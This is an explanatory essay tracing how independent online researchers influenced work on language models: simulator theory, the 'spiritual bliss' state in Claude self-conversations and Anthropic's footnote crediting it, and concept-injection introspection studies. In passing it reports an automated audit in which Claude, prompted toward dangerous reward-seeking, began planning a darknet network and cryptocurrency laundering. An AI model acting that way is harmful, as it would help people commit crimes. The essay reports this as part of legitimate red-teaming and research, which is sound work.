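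The critics of Conjecture who thought most people working on language model alignment already saw things this way may therefore have been right about specialists. In the comments under *Simulators*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed that the claims were mostly obvious to anyone who had used language models a lot. But he wasn't surprised that they were new to LessWrong readers who knew the theory of goal-seeking agents but had little experience with the models.

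Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained instead that the main thesis was wrong and had led people to confident false conclusions. Predicting text can require abilities that its author never used. If a web page lists a large number followed by its two prime factors, the author could have made the list by multiplying the factors, but a model that predicts it perfectly has to factor the number. Habryka also doubted that a model contains anything like a simulated human mind. And if "simulator" only meant something that produces one token after another, he didn't see what predictions followed from the term, since one could say much the same of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess by looking ahead.

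Charlie Steiner, another commenter, replied that AlphaZero, given the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game, could not continue in Carlsen's style, whereas a language model's training makes it good at this kind of continuation. Shah restated the theory as practical advice, which was to work out what kind of process probably produced the text so far and expect a base model to continue as that process would. He accepted that this did not explain how the model does it. Habryka said that Shah did not seem to have drawn any of the false conclusions Habryka was worried about. Only a modest rule of thumb about what base models write survived the argument, but it does explain the two alignment articles.

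### Telling a source from a courtesy citation

If the idea was already circulating, a citation of janus is weak evidence of influence by itself. The best evidence is a statement from an author who had little to gain by making it, such as Shanahan's. The order of his papers supports his statement. In a paper he first drafted in December 2022, he mostly urged people to be careful about saying that language models believe things. By the following May, he had a way for people to keep using such words safely, and he credits much of it to janus.

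The citation of janus is weaker evidence of influence in Anthropic's paper than in Shanahan's. Shanahan was writing for *Nature*, where citing a pseudonymous forum post does little to impress readers, and academics who cite out of politeness usually choose senior colleagues and likely reviewers. Many readers of Anthropic's alignment research know janus's work, and some would have complained if Marks and colleagues had left it out.

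Specific borrowings are better evidence of janus's influence than general agreement. Hubinger and colleagues quote a thesis that janus had named, and Shanahan and colleagues use "simulacra", a word few people would choose independently. Marks and colleagues use "persona", but that is an ordinary word they could have got from many places. Their comparison with physics is closer to janus's writing, but it had been circulating for more than three years by 2026, so they could have got it indirectly.

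Marks commented on *The Void* eight months before his own paper came out, which is evidence of contact in Anthropic's case. But he and his colleagues say they had found this way of thinking useful for several years, so they can't have first met it in *The Void*. They may have got it from *Simulators*, from Hubinger after he joined the company, or from the colleagues who made the first assistant in 2021. Dated internal Anthropic notes could show which. If staff were already describing assistants as characters before *Simulators* was posted in September 2022, janus gave the company some vocabulary at most. There would be a good case that *Simulators* was the source if they began doing so in the months after it appeared, and in janus's terms.

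## How did conversations between copies of Claude get into a system card?

Explorers were posting conversations between copies of Claude more than a year before Anthropic reported on them. The history is easier to trace here than for simulator theory, because the posts have dates, two Anthropic researchers have described what they expected to find, and Anthropic changed the credit in its system card after publishing it.

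To make a chatbot talk to itself, someone passes each copy's reply to the other copy as if a user had typed it. The same model writes both sides, so both speakers have the same habits, and each reply builds on a transcript already full of them. The results are not always strange. In January 2023, before Claude was on sale, goodside (2023) copied messages back and forth between two Claudes and called it a "failed experiment" because the conversation was boring. A third Claude, brought in to help, told the other two to touch grass. That was a much earlier model, and copying by hand probably kept the conversations short.

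### The infinite backrooms

On 19 March 2024, two weeks after Anthropic released Claude 3, the technologist Andy Ayrey announced a website of conversations between two copies of Claude 3 Opus, which he called the infinite backrooms. According to Know Your Meme's *Claude Backrooms*, an entry that the site was still checking, one copy pretended to be a computer's command line and the other typed commands into it. The prompt for the imaginary computer came from an X user called karan4d, who had posted it four days earlier.

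In one early conversation, a human wrote a long message to prepare one of the copies. The human proposed "exploring the boundaries of your cognition", offered a stop command in case things got too intense, and said that another copy had already tried this and "found the experience quite expansive and illuminating". A few turns later, the copies were writing about the eschaton, the end of the world.

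The introduction was very leading. The imaginary computer also seems to have had its own effect, since two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o in a similar set-up wrote cryptic files about paradox and recursion. The style of the backrooms therefore wasn't unique to Claude.

Janus posted a result from the site on the day it launched and noted that the conversations seemed to converge on particular themes. The site had more than 200 conversations, so a reader could have counted how many showed those themes. This made it better evidence than a screenshot, but only about what happens when someone starts with prompts like Ayrey's. By early April, the X user deepfates was complaining about an update to Claude that might have made the backrooms less esoteric.

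The site then became famous for other reasons. With some goading from Ayrey, one conversation produced a mock scripture about goatse, an obscene image that pranksters tricked people into opening. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that this was a sticky meme "being created by two AIs yapping with each other". He then developed a model based on his own interactions with the system. The bot, Truth Terminal, promoted a cryptocurrency named after the image, according to Know Your Meme. A researcher who found this material in 2024 had good reason to suspect that people were steering it.

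### What the researchers expected

When Fish first saw such a conversation, he assumed that some unusual prompting had caused the behaviour. In the *Asterisk* interview, Eaton recalled that Bowman had assumed the same. Bowman did not dispute this, and said that learning otherwise had been his "big update too".

Bowman and Fish had seen two kinds of transcript, though, and their guess was right about one of them. Most of the backrooms transcripts Bowman had seen were prophecies about the end of the world, written in the style of a computer terminal, and did not seem particularly blissful. He had also seen some blissful conversations "go by here and there". The prophecies came from people who used elaborate prompts, but the blissful conversations turned out to need almost no prompting.

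### What Anthropic did and found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include an assessment of model welfare, meaning whether a model might have experiences or interests that matter morally. For this assessment, Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4. Fish wanted to lead the models as little as possible, so they received minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom" and "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". He had set up software to sort the conversations by topic and mood, and spent "one surreal night" reading them.

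In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other lavishly, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached talk of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space instead of ordinary sentences. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor state is a pattern that conversations tend to settle into from many different starting points.

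Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, an average of 96 times, or about three times a turn. "Eternal" appeared in all but one conversation and "dance" in all but two.

Emoji use varied much more. Eaton opened the interview with a line that ended in three spirals, but spiral emoji appeared in only 33 of the 200 conversations. The average was 15 per conversation, but a single conversation contained 2,725 of the total of about 3,000. Quoted excerpts can therefore give a misleading idea of a typical conversation, even when the general pattern is very common.

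Anthropic did not give an exact figure for how many of these conversations ended in bliss. It reported that 90–100% turned to consciousness, and wrote only that "most" turned to cosmic unity. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* nevertheless puts the share that ended in bliss at about 100%.

The blissful state also appeared in tests unrelated to welfare. In its automated audits, Anthropic had one model play a human user and try to make another behave badly. Researchers wrote 207 starting instructions, and the conversations usually ran to 32 turns, though some reached 100. Even when the tested model had a particular task or role, sometimes a harmful one, it entered the blissful state within 50 turns about 13% of the time. In one audit meant to elicit dangerous reward-seeking, Claude began by planning a darknet network and cryptocurrency laundering, and ended by mentioning a "gateless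 gate" and a title of the Buddha.

The auditor in these audits was also based on Claude, which weakens them as evidence of how Claude behaves with people. A separate analysis in the same card covered 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of Opus 4. Anthropic screened the conversations for signs of extreme happiness and found them in 1,787. In 3.87% of those, Claude and the user explored consciousness in playful, high-energy exchanges. That is about 69 conversations, or one in 3,600 of the full set. The screen may have missed calmer examples, and most people don't talk to a chatbot for 50 turns, but the state was evidently rare in ordinary use.

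Explorers had been right that the blissful conversations did not depend on an elaborate prompt. But Bowman failed to get prophecy from prompts in the style of the backrooms, which counted against the explorers because it meant the most famous transcripts were a poor guide to what Claude Opus 4 would do. Those transcripts may still have been typical of Claude 3 Opus with Ayrey's prompts. Bowman wrote his own prompts, ran them in Anthropic's existing software and tested newer models, and he accepted that something about his experiments might have affected the results. A fair replication would run the original prompts on Claude 3 Opus a few hundred times and count how often prophecy appeared.

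### The footnote

When Anthropic first published the card in May 2025, it credited no outside observer for the blissful conversations. It wrote that it had observed the same state in other Claude models and outside the open-ended experiments. On 16 July it changed "We have observed" to "has been observed" and added a footnote linking to three posts on X as examples, two from janus's account repligate and one from the account anthrupad.

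X numbers its posts by time, so the links show their dates. The first is from 19 March 2024, the day the backrooms launched, and may be the one in which janus noted the recurring themes. The other two are from November and December 2024. All three are at least five months older than the card, so the explorers cannot have been copying Anthropic.

The credit is very modest. The account names appear only inside the web addresses, and a reader has to know that repligate is janus. Anthropic cites the posts as examples of the state in other models and settings, but doesn't state that the posters found it first or that its own researchers had read the posts beforehand. The card's list of changes says only "Added footnote 28". Somebody may have complained, or a member of staff may have noticed the omission. The new wording was more accurate, because the old sentence implied that Anthropic alone had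 made the observation.

### Why it happens

Scott Alexander proposed on Astral Codex Ten that a slight tendency grows when a model keeps responding to its own output. He compared it to repeatedly passing a picture through an image generator, where a small bias can end in a grotesque caricature. Bowman thought this was about right. In his view, post-training teaches Claude to take conversations in a warm, curious direction, and doing that for 50 rounds produces mantras and spiral emoji.

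Fish was surprised that the conversations nearly always went to the same extreme, though not that they went to an extreme. He suggested that the tendency toward this one might be only slightly stronger than the others. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each turn makes a conversation 10% more spiritual and 5% more humorous. After 30 turns it would be about 17 times as spiritual (1.1³⁰) and 4 times as humorous (1.05³⁰). After 50 turns it would be about 117 times as spiritual and 11 times as humorous. A small difference in tendency would then decide how almost every long conversation ended.

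Clara Collier, the other interviewer, pointed out that if each copy exaggerates what the other has just written, the conversations should become more and more manic, but they eventually calm down. Bowman described many turns of nothing followed by a single candle emoji. Fish agreed that the conversations go through distinct phases, which exaggeration alone doesn't explain. Feedback could still be part of the explanation if the copies also match each other's length and tone, since one short, quiet reply would then lead to a shorter one.

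The forum post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* treats bliss as one case of a general tendency of language models. Two models talking without particular instructions usually fall into a loop and elaborate on one theme in ever grander language. In the post's example, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from another company, went from the nature of consciousness to "cosmic comedy" and consciousness giggling at itself. This explains why such conversations escalate, but not why two Claudes so reliably ended up thanking each other and falling silent.

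Being unable to end the conversation probably mattered too. Bowman noticed that copies with a subject to discuss would reach a natural stopping point, become grateful for the discussion and then drift into bliss. Copies that were free to leave usually did so before the bliss, while they were still discussing philosophy and thanking each other. The later stages might therefore be what Claude writes when a conversation is over but the software keeps requiring another reply. Fish mentioned a less comfortable reading, also consistent with the early exits, in which the models don't want to enter this state but the set-up forces them to.

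Simulator theory implies that the instructions may matter too. Science fiction often features an AI that meets another AI and has complete freedom, and a model might infer that characters in that situation discuss consciousness. Researchers could test this by using the same instructions but telling each copy that its partner is human. If the copies then talked about football or gardening, the premise would explain much of the talk about consciousness.

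Explorers may also have influenced the model directly. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 partly on public web pages from as late as March 2025, when the backrooms had been online for a year. Bowman also thought that transcripts of language models affect later models more than other writing about AI does. But he was discussing transcripts from one of Anthropic's own studies, which had visibly affected Claude 4 and ran to about 150,000 pages. If the backrooms had had a similar effect, prophecy should have been easy to elicit from Opus 4, but Bowman got hardly any. Janus's first post was also about a model that Anthropic had finished before the backrooms existed. Explorers' transcripts may have strengthened the tendency a little, but they are unlikely to have created it.

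Anthropic says it did not train for the behaviour on purpose. It did train Claude to have certain character traits, so the warmth that started the process may have been deliberate. Bowman pointed out that older models differ in nearly everything, including their original training data, so comparing them does not show which part of training was responsible. When asked why the behaviour kept happening, Fish said they had hoped somebody else would work it out after they published.

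Anthropic also showed Claude Opus 4 some of the transcripts and asked for its interpretation. Claude expressed wonder, described the conversations as joyous if it has any experiences at all, and recommended continuing them. These replies are weak evidence, because Eleos AI Research, which interviewed the model for the same card, found that simple changes in prompting could lead it to insist that it was a person or to largely dismiss the idea that it had any welfare.

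### The bliss disappears

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported the same kind of experiment on several generations of models. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each model, using variations on the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". It sorted the conversations by main topic and by how they ended, so readers finally had percentages for the endings.

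The blissful ending appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the successor to Opus 4. Anthropic had reported it in "most" such conversations for Opus 4, but the two figures aren't really comparable. In 2025 Anthropic counted themes such as cosmic unity, which a conversation can reach in ordinary prose, while in 2026 it looked for long runs of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji.

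From the Claude 4.5 generation onward, the blissful ending disappeared and other patterns replaced it. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 57% of conversations, and copies of Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66%. Copies of Mythos Preview mostly stayed coherent, but 55% of their conversations ended in a circular discussion of why they couldn't conclude. In one conversation, they wrote a sonnet together and then said goodbye several times, using handshake emoji and finally a turtle emoji.

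The topics also changed. Consciousness was the main subject of 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but of fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of the Mythos Preview conversations were mainly about uncertainty, often the model's uncertainty about its own experience, which is closely related to consciousness.

These results fit the idea that long conversations degenerate because the models can't leave, and that a model's training determines what the conversations degenerate into. All of the models had to keep going for 30 turns, and Anthropic found that their conversations generally lost direction without an outside goal. The newer models are more capable, but they end up discussing how to say goodbye. This rules out the idea that two copies of any sufficiently capable model will discover the same mystical truths, which some admirers of the backrooms would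 have liked to believe.

Anthropic may have deliberately trained against the bliss, or the bliss may have faded as a side effect of other changes to Claude's character. The three posts in the footnote record the behaviour in models that came before Opus 4, which is useful now that it no longer occurs in new ones.

### How much influence?

This case reaches the fourth of the five grades, credit by name, though the names appear only inside web addresses in the footnote. Bowman's test prompts had already reached the third grade, use in an experiment.

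However, the third and fourth grades apply to different observations. Bowman is known to have used the prophecies, but he failed to reproduce them, and the card's account of the bliss leaves them out. The footnote credits posts about the bliss, but Anthropic's researchers found it in experiments that they have not traced to any explorer. There is no public evidence that a post led Fish to connect two copies of Claude. Connecting them is an obvious step for someone who wants to know what a model does when nobody gives it a task, and Goodside had tried it in 2023.

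There is good reason to doubt that the case reaches the fifth grade. The bliss appeared in about one in eight of the audits in which Claude had a specific task. Anthropic's researchers would have read those transcripts anyway, so they would probably have found it within weeks even if nobody had posted about it. Explorers could still have helped them recognise it sooner or take it more seriously, but neither Bowman nor Fish has said that they did.

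## How did an argument about introspection become a tested, published result?

In September 2025, janus argued on X that a language model can, in principle, draw on its own earlier internal states. The influence of this argument is easier to trace than that of the posts about copies of Claude, because the person who tested it included a summary of it in the experiment and credited janus. Within a year, a university research group had a paper on the subject at a major machine learning conference, but by then the evidence that janus's argument had helped looked weaker than it had at first.

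### Two routes through a model

Janus was replying to people who say that a model cannot know what it was doing a moment ago because it has access only to the text. The reply depends on how information moves through a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

One route runs upwards, as each layer adds to a token's vector and passes it to the next layer. The other runs sideways, from earlier tokens to later ones. At every layer, the model computes two more vectors for each token, a key and a value. For a later token, it computes a query, which works like a search term, and compares it with the earlier tokens' keys at that layer. It then adds in a blend of those tokens' values, weighted towards the closest matches. The values come from the model's internal state at each position, so they can carry much more than the word itself. Software usually stores the keys and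 values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

Janus then counted the routes. Suppose information has to reach a point that is *m* tokens later and *n* layers higher. It needs *m* steps to the right and *n* steps up, and it can take them in any order. The number of possible routes is the number of ways to choose which steps go up:

*C*(*m* + *n*, *n*) = (*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! × *n*!)

For three tokens and two layers, the number of routes is 120 / (6 × 2) = 10. One goes up twice and then right three times, and another goes right, up, right, up, right. For 1,000 tokens and 64 layers, the number is about 10¹⁰⁴, while the visible universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

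This number shows how many routes information could take, not whether models introspect. Training may have left most of the routes carrying nothing useful, and together they can't deliver more information than the vectors at the far end can hold. Janus accepted that how models use these routes is a separate question, but also thought it likely that transformers experience memory as continuous in time, much as people do. That doesn't follow from the wiring, which only shows that the architecture doesn't rule introspection out. Finding out whether models do it would require an experiment.

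### Concept injection

Anthropic published such an experiment the following month. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes concept injection, in which researchers add a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity and test whether the model reports the concept. The work covers nine released Claude models and must have taken a good while, so janus's post is unlikely to have prompted it.

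Lindsey got a pattern for bread by recording the model's activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind and would do so on half the trials, and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, wrote coherently, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

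At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect a thought. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the reply denied any injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey tested whether the model said yes only because doing so let it talk about the concept. He added an instruction to talk about any concept it chose if it had detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. He also injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the injections didn't make the model say yes more often.

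Another of his experiments bears more directly on janus's argument. He asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether Claude had meant to say it, Claude usually said it was an accident. If he injected the pattern for bread into Claude's activity before the word appeared, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the word had no such effect. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state earlier in the text, which the sideways route makes possible.

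### A replication by thebes

Outsiders could not repeat this work on Claude because Anthropic does not let them alter the model's internals. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (December 2025), thebes, writing as vgel, tried it on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that anyone can download.

In Lindsey's main experiment, the pattern stayed active while Claude answered. Thebes used repeng to make patterns for "cat" and "bread" and applied them only while the model read an opening message and a fixed, empty reply. Thebes then switched the pattern off and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought. The text was the same with or without an injection, so the only trace of the pattern was in the KV cache.

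Thebes measured the probability of "yes" as the model's next word, and injecting "cat" raised it from 0.15% to 0.52%. The model's answer was still no, so the experiment would have looked like a failure if thebes had only read the answers.

Thebes then expanded the opening message to tell the model that people who say it cannot introspect are mistaken, summarise janus's post, including the formula for the number of paths, and quote the abstract of Lindsey's paper. For comparison, thebes replaced the added text with the same amount of lorem ipsum, a mock Latin filler. While fixing the code, thebes had also accidentally used a prompt that included the introspection text but gave the wrong location for the injection, and kept it as a fourth version to test.

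| Text in the opening message | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with "cat" injected |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 0.15% | 0.52% |
| Helpful text | 0.76% | 53% |
| Helpful text, wrong location given | 3.3% | 22% |
| Filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% |

For "bread", the helpful text raised the probability of "yes" under injection from 0.19% to 20%. Naming the concept was much harder. Even when thebes started the model's answer for it, the probability of "cat" as the next word peaked at about half a percent.

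The table is good evidence that the helpful text did more than lengthen the prompt. But it cannot show that janus's argument helped, because the same text also contained Lindsey's abstract, which included the claim that models can notice injected concepts. Testing each half separately would settle this with fairly little work.

### From blog post to paper

Thebes did this work between jobs, with computing time from the company Prime Intellect, and then joined the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague. Whether the result led to the job isn't public. If it did, the group could judge a finished experiment with published code, whereas Conjecture had hired janus mainly for work janus had yet to write.

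Under the name Theia Pearson-Vogel, thebes turned the post into a paper with Martin Vanek, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit. The post covered two concepts, one model and a handful of prompts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used nine concepts, trained the pattern for each one ten times, and tested 24 prompts, which combined four descriptions of the injection with six choices of added text. They also repeated the work on two larger models. The whole project took about 600 hours of GPU time, which is very little by AI companies' standards.

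The main result held on average across the nine concepts. Injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3% when the prompt correctly described the injection but had no added text, and from 0.8% to 39.9% with the helpful text.

The team also found a better way to test whether the model could identify the injected concept. They gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts in shuffled order, asked for a number, and used the logit lens to read its guess from a layer just below the top. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of information. The guesses supplied 0.61 bits without added text, 1.05 bits with the helpful text, and 1.66 bits with the best of the 24 prompts.

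Results varied widely between concepts. With the helpful text, the model picked "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the injected concept, but it also leaned towards "programming" for the others, giving it an average probability of 43% across all nine injections. When "cats" was injected, the model picked it only 0.4% of the time, although "cat" had been the blog post's main example. The model could evidently retrieve some information about some of the concepts, since random guesses would have supplied about zero bits, but it was far from identifying them reliably.

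Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also dropped one of the blog post's conclusions in the larger study. Thebes had injected a pattern taken from a version of the model that had begun to misbehave broadly because of training on insecure code, and concluded that the original model could detect it. When the team tested this again, such injections shifted answers about the injection by only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with 12 to 17 for questions like whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

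Vgel, Vaněk and colleagues cite janus's X post as the source of the explanation in their helpful text. In a forum post about the paper, they also thank janus for feedback and Antra Tessera, Wyatt Walls and xlr8harder, among others, for comments on early versions. Antra had earlier suggested searching for the best layers to inject. The explorers thus informally reviewed a university paper, and janus supplied part of its experimental material.

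The study used janus's argument in an experiment and credited janus by name. It is less clear that the study depended on janus. Thebes's blog post presents the work as a replication of Anthropic's result, which would have been just as interesting without janus's post, and someone who builds tools for steering models could have explained the KV cache without help. Janus's main effect was most likely on the wording of one prompt. The idea also reached a university by an unusual route. An explorer who already knew janus's work became a professional researcher, so no one already in the profession had to find janus's post and decide to trust it.

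### What the added controls took away

That one prompt would matter a great deal if a correct explanation of the architecture really helped a model introspect. Early on, it was natural to think so. In the abstract on the conference's website, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues credit the improvement to "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms". In the current version, the abstract has only "a document arguing that AI introspection is possible".

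The added controls give good reasons for this caution. The team scored each prompt by its accuracy, the average of how often the model says yes after an injection and how often it says no without one:

accuracy = ½ × [*P*(yes | injection) + *P*(no | no injection)]

A model that ignores the injection scores 50%. The correct description with the helpful text scores ½ × (39.9% + 99.2%), or about 70%.

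Among prompts with the correct description, the helpful text did much better than the alternatives, which now included a history of introspection in human psychology and a cheerful text about balcony gardening. The gardening text began by telling the model that it was wrong to think it couldn't grow vegetables. None of the alternatives scored above 57%, so neither a positive tone nor the general topic explains the improvement.

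But accuracy with the helpful text was even higher, at 84%, when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights, so the model doesn't seem to need a true account of what happened to it.

The helpful text wasn't necessary either. The researchers also tried a vaguer prompt, saying only that they might make some concept more salient and asking whether one seemed "particularly salient" at the moment. Accuracy was 68% with no added text. The best addition was a few paragraphs of lorem ipsum, which raised accuracy to 84%, higher than with the correct description, janus's explanation and Anthropic's abstract together.

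Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught the model to deny having internal states, so that a technical question about injected thoughts triggers the denial and only a strong argument overcomes it. A vague question might never trigger the denial. They also note that the vague question may simply be easier, because a model injected with a thought about cats could say that something seems salient without noticing anything odd about its own state.

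Results from the larger models weakened the case further. With the helpful text, Llama-3.3-70B usually claimed to detect an injection whether or not there had been one, and its accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, worse than chance. It said yes 97% of the time when there had been no injection, so given its overall accuracy, it must have said yes only about 73% of the time when there had been one. Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6% with the correct description and the helpful text, but other texts worked about as well.

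The evidence that janus's explanation helps models introspect therefore comes from one model and two of the four descriptions, and it cannot separate the effect of janus's words from that of Lindsey's. Janus's original claim has stronger support. The team had switched the pattern off before asking, so any difference in the answers had to come from stored internal states. Models can use the sideways route to report on their earlier states, at least when someone has tampered with them heavily.

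### Was the model just more inclined to say "yes"?

Even that depends on whether the model was reporting anything. An injection could make a model more likely to answer yes to every question. It could also make the model less certain, which raises the entropy of its answer. A model that would firmly have answered no then moves towards even odds of yes and no, which looks like detection if the question is about injected thoughts.

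The physicist Victor Godet argued in *Introspection or confusion?* that small models mostly show this kind of confusion. In Mistral 22B, he saw the same pattern with an unrelated control question as with the question about injected thoughts, and he found the effect even in models with about a billion parameters or fewer. He also raised the objection under thebes's post, writing that the injections were very strong and that thebes seemed to have cherry-picked the layers.

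Thebes replied that injections do add noise, but how much depends on their strength. At a strength of 500 instead of 20, the model said yes half the time after a "bread" injection even without the helpful text, but it also said yes to half the control questions, which didn't happen at 20. Thebes also had a good answer on cherry-picking. A search over layers had found a range that gave 89% for "cat" and 73% for "bread", but thebes left it out of the main results because applying the pattern there no longer made the model talk about cats.

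The control questions in the blog post were less reassuring than they looked. Questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater have obvious answers, so the probability of "yes" started near zero and could multiply several times without anyone noticing. Injecting "cat" raised it from 0.001% to 0.005%, roughly a fivefold increase in the odds. For the question about injected thoughts, the odds rose about 3.5-fold without the helpful text and about 150-fold with it. Thebes used the helpful text with all the control questions, so they can be fairly compared only with the 150-fold increase, which is far larger than theirs. The tiny shift without the text, which first convinced thebes that the model was "subtly introspecting", could well have been noise.

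Questions the model is unsure about make a stricter control, because a small push visibly changes the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used several that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With the correct description, injections shifted the answers to these questions by up to 26 percentage points. With some of the added texts, injections shifted these answers more than they shifted the answer about injected thoughts. With the helpful text, they shifted the answer about injected thoughts more, by 39 points.

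The team also injected random patterns of the same size as the real ones. Across 16 prompts, these raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. This is strong evidence that noise doesn't explain the effect, at least for this model at this injection strength. The numbered list adds to the case, because a habit of saying yes or general uncertainty wouldn't help a model pick the right number from a shuffled list.

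In some other models, the objection is correct. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. The injections pushed the model towards "yes" almost equally on the question about injected thoughts and on factual questions with the answer "no", with a correlation of 0.999. A model that detected injections would respond more strongly to the question about them, so this correlation can't confirm detection, although an appendix to the paper presents it as confirmation.

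Godet avoided the problem in *Introspection via localization* (2025) by replacing yes-or-no questions with questions about location. He injected a pattern into one part of a text and asked the model where it was. A general push towards "yes" cannot favour one location over another. He found that models with only a few billion parameters could locate the pattern.

Hahami and colleagues adopted the test. They injected a concept into one of several numbered sentences and moved it through every position, so that a preference for particular numbers would cancel out. With five sentences (20% by chance), the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored about 88% at the best layer and strength. In a separate ten-sentence run (10% by chance), it averaged only 16.8% over all layers and strengths. So a model that fails the yes-or-no test can pass a fairer one, but only within a narrow range of settings.

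*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that three models beat chance at a similar task, picking out the altered position from ten candidates, even when the researchers shuffled the positions' labels. The models failed when the researchers injected random patterns of the same size or wrote the concept's name into the text instead. But *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) points out that an injection may leave a trace that is easy to read, so a model could succeed at such tasks without any general ability to inspect its own workings.

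In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald take a middle position, arguing that models can detect that something unusual has happened but often can't tell what, and fall back on common guesses such as "apple". Thebes and colleagues had noticed similar guesses when they asked their model an open question. They think the shuffled list reveals some knowledge of the content, but accept Lederman and Mahowald's point that it may show only that the injected pattern is still present, not that the model recognises it as something that happened to it.

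Thebes's claims have narrowed as a result. In the blog post, Thebes announced that small models can introspect. The paper still calls this introspection, but an appendix gives it a plainer name, "concept-specific intervention reporting", and says that the results do not require the model to monitor its own states in any richer sense.

### Who has used the work since

The most important response came within months, from people close to Anthropic. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) cites both the blog post and the paper. Its two lead researchers were in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and one of their advisers was Lindsey, whose experiment thebes had originally set out to replicate.

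Macar and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and worked out much of how it detects an injection. Some internal features, which they call gates, make the model answer "no" by default. A very large number of other features each respond weakly to particular kinds of injected pattern, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers removed the part of the model's activity that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

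This fits the suggestion that models learn to deny what they could otherwise report. But post-training as a whole seems to create the ability to detect injections and then make models less likely to use it. The base version of Gemma answered yes about 40% of the time whether or not there had been an injection, so it could not tell the difference. In OLMo, another open model, the ability appeared at the stage of post-training that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another.

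Macar and colleagues also found evidence against a simple bias towards saying yes. For pairs of concepts that the model was good at detecting, pushing its activity from one concept towards the other and pushing it back both triggered detection in 23% of cases. If a single direction made the model say yes, pushing the opposite way should have made it say no.

The results don't carry over to every model. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports no successes by Lindsey's standard in 400 trials on a model more than ten times the size of thebes's. The test covered only two concepts and used a compressed version of the model. The paper cites the work by thebes and colleagues as a sign that a model may hold a signal that never reaches its answers, but notes that a shift in probabilities isn't directly comparable to a correct verbal report. Thebes's model would almost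 certainly have failed the stricter test too, since it could rarely name a concept without a list.

In their summary of the paper, Macar and colleagues repeat the rise from 0.3% to 39.9% and attribute it to "accurate information about introspection mechanisms". The false description and the lorem ipsum later cast doubt on this interpretation. Their summary doesn't mention janus, so readers who know the result only from it would not learn that part of that information came from a post on X.

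## Did the influence improve research agendas or distort them?

Explorers helped research most when they described behaviour that nobody was measuring yet, but they did some harm when they attached a wrong explanation and other people repeated it. Janus's essay on mode collapse did both. It gave a good description of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs lose variety and it assigns very high probability to a few continuations. But it blamed this on RLHF, which OpenAI had not used on the model in question.

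### What janus saw

Janus posted *Mysteries of mode collapse*, whose title originally ended with "due to RLHF", on LessWrong in November 2022. Janus mostly tested text-davinci-002, a post-trained model that OpenAI sold through its API, and compared it with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model.

When janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?", it tended to reply that there was no single answer, in nearly the same words each time. It often gave its next token a probability above 99%, while davinci's replies varied widely. At first janus suspected that the model had learned to answer controversial questions tactfully and was applying this too broadly. That seemed less likely after janus asked for a story, in the clipped style of the forum 4chan, about a lawyer acting for Google's chatbot LaMDA. The narrator soon gave up and left in almost every version, though OpenAI had presumably not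 trained the model on many such stories.

Janus also asked for random numbers, a test that Scott Alexander had already publicised. For numbers from 0 to 100, text-davinci-002's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. Davinci was only slightly biased towards 42. People are bad at choosing random numbers, so a model that imitates people might be too. To rule out this explanation, janus tried prompts in which someone merely reports the roll of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 was still biased towards the highest number. It did better than davinci when janus had it imitate a Python interpreter, giving a fairly even spread.

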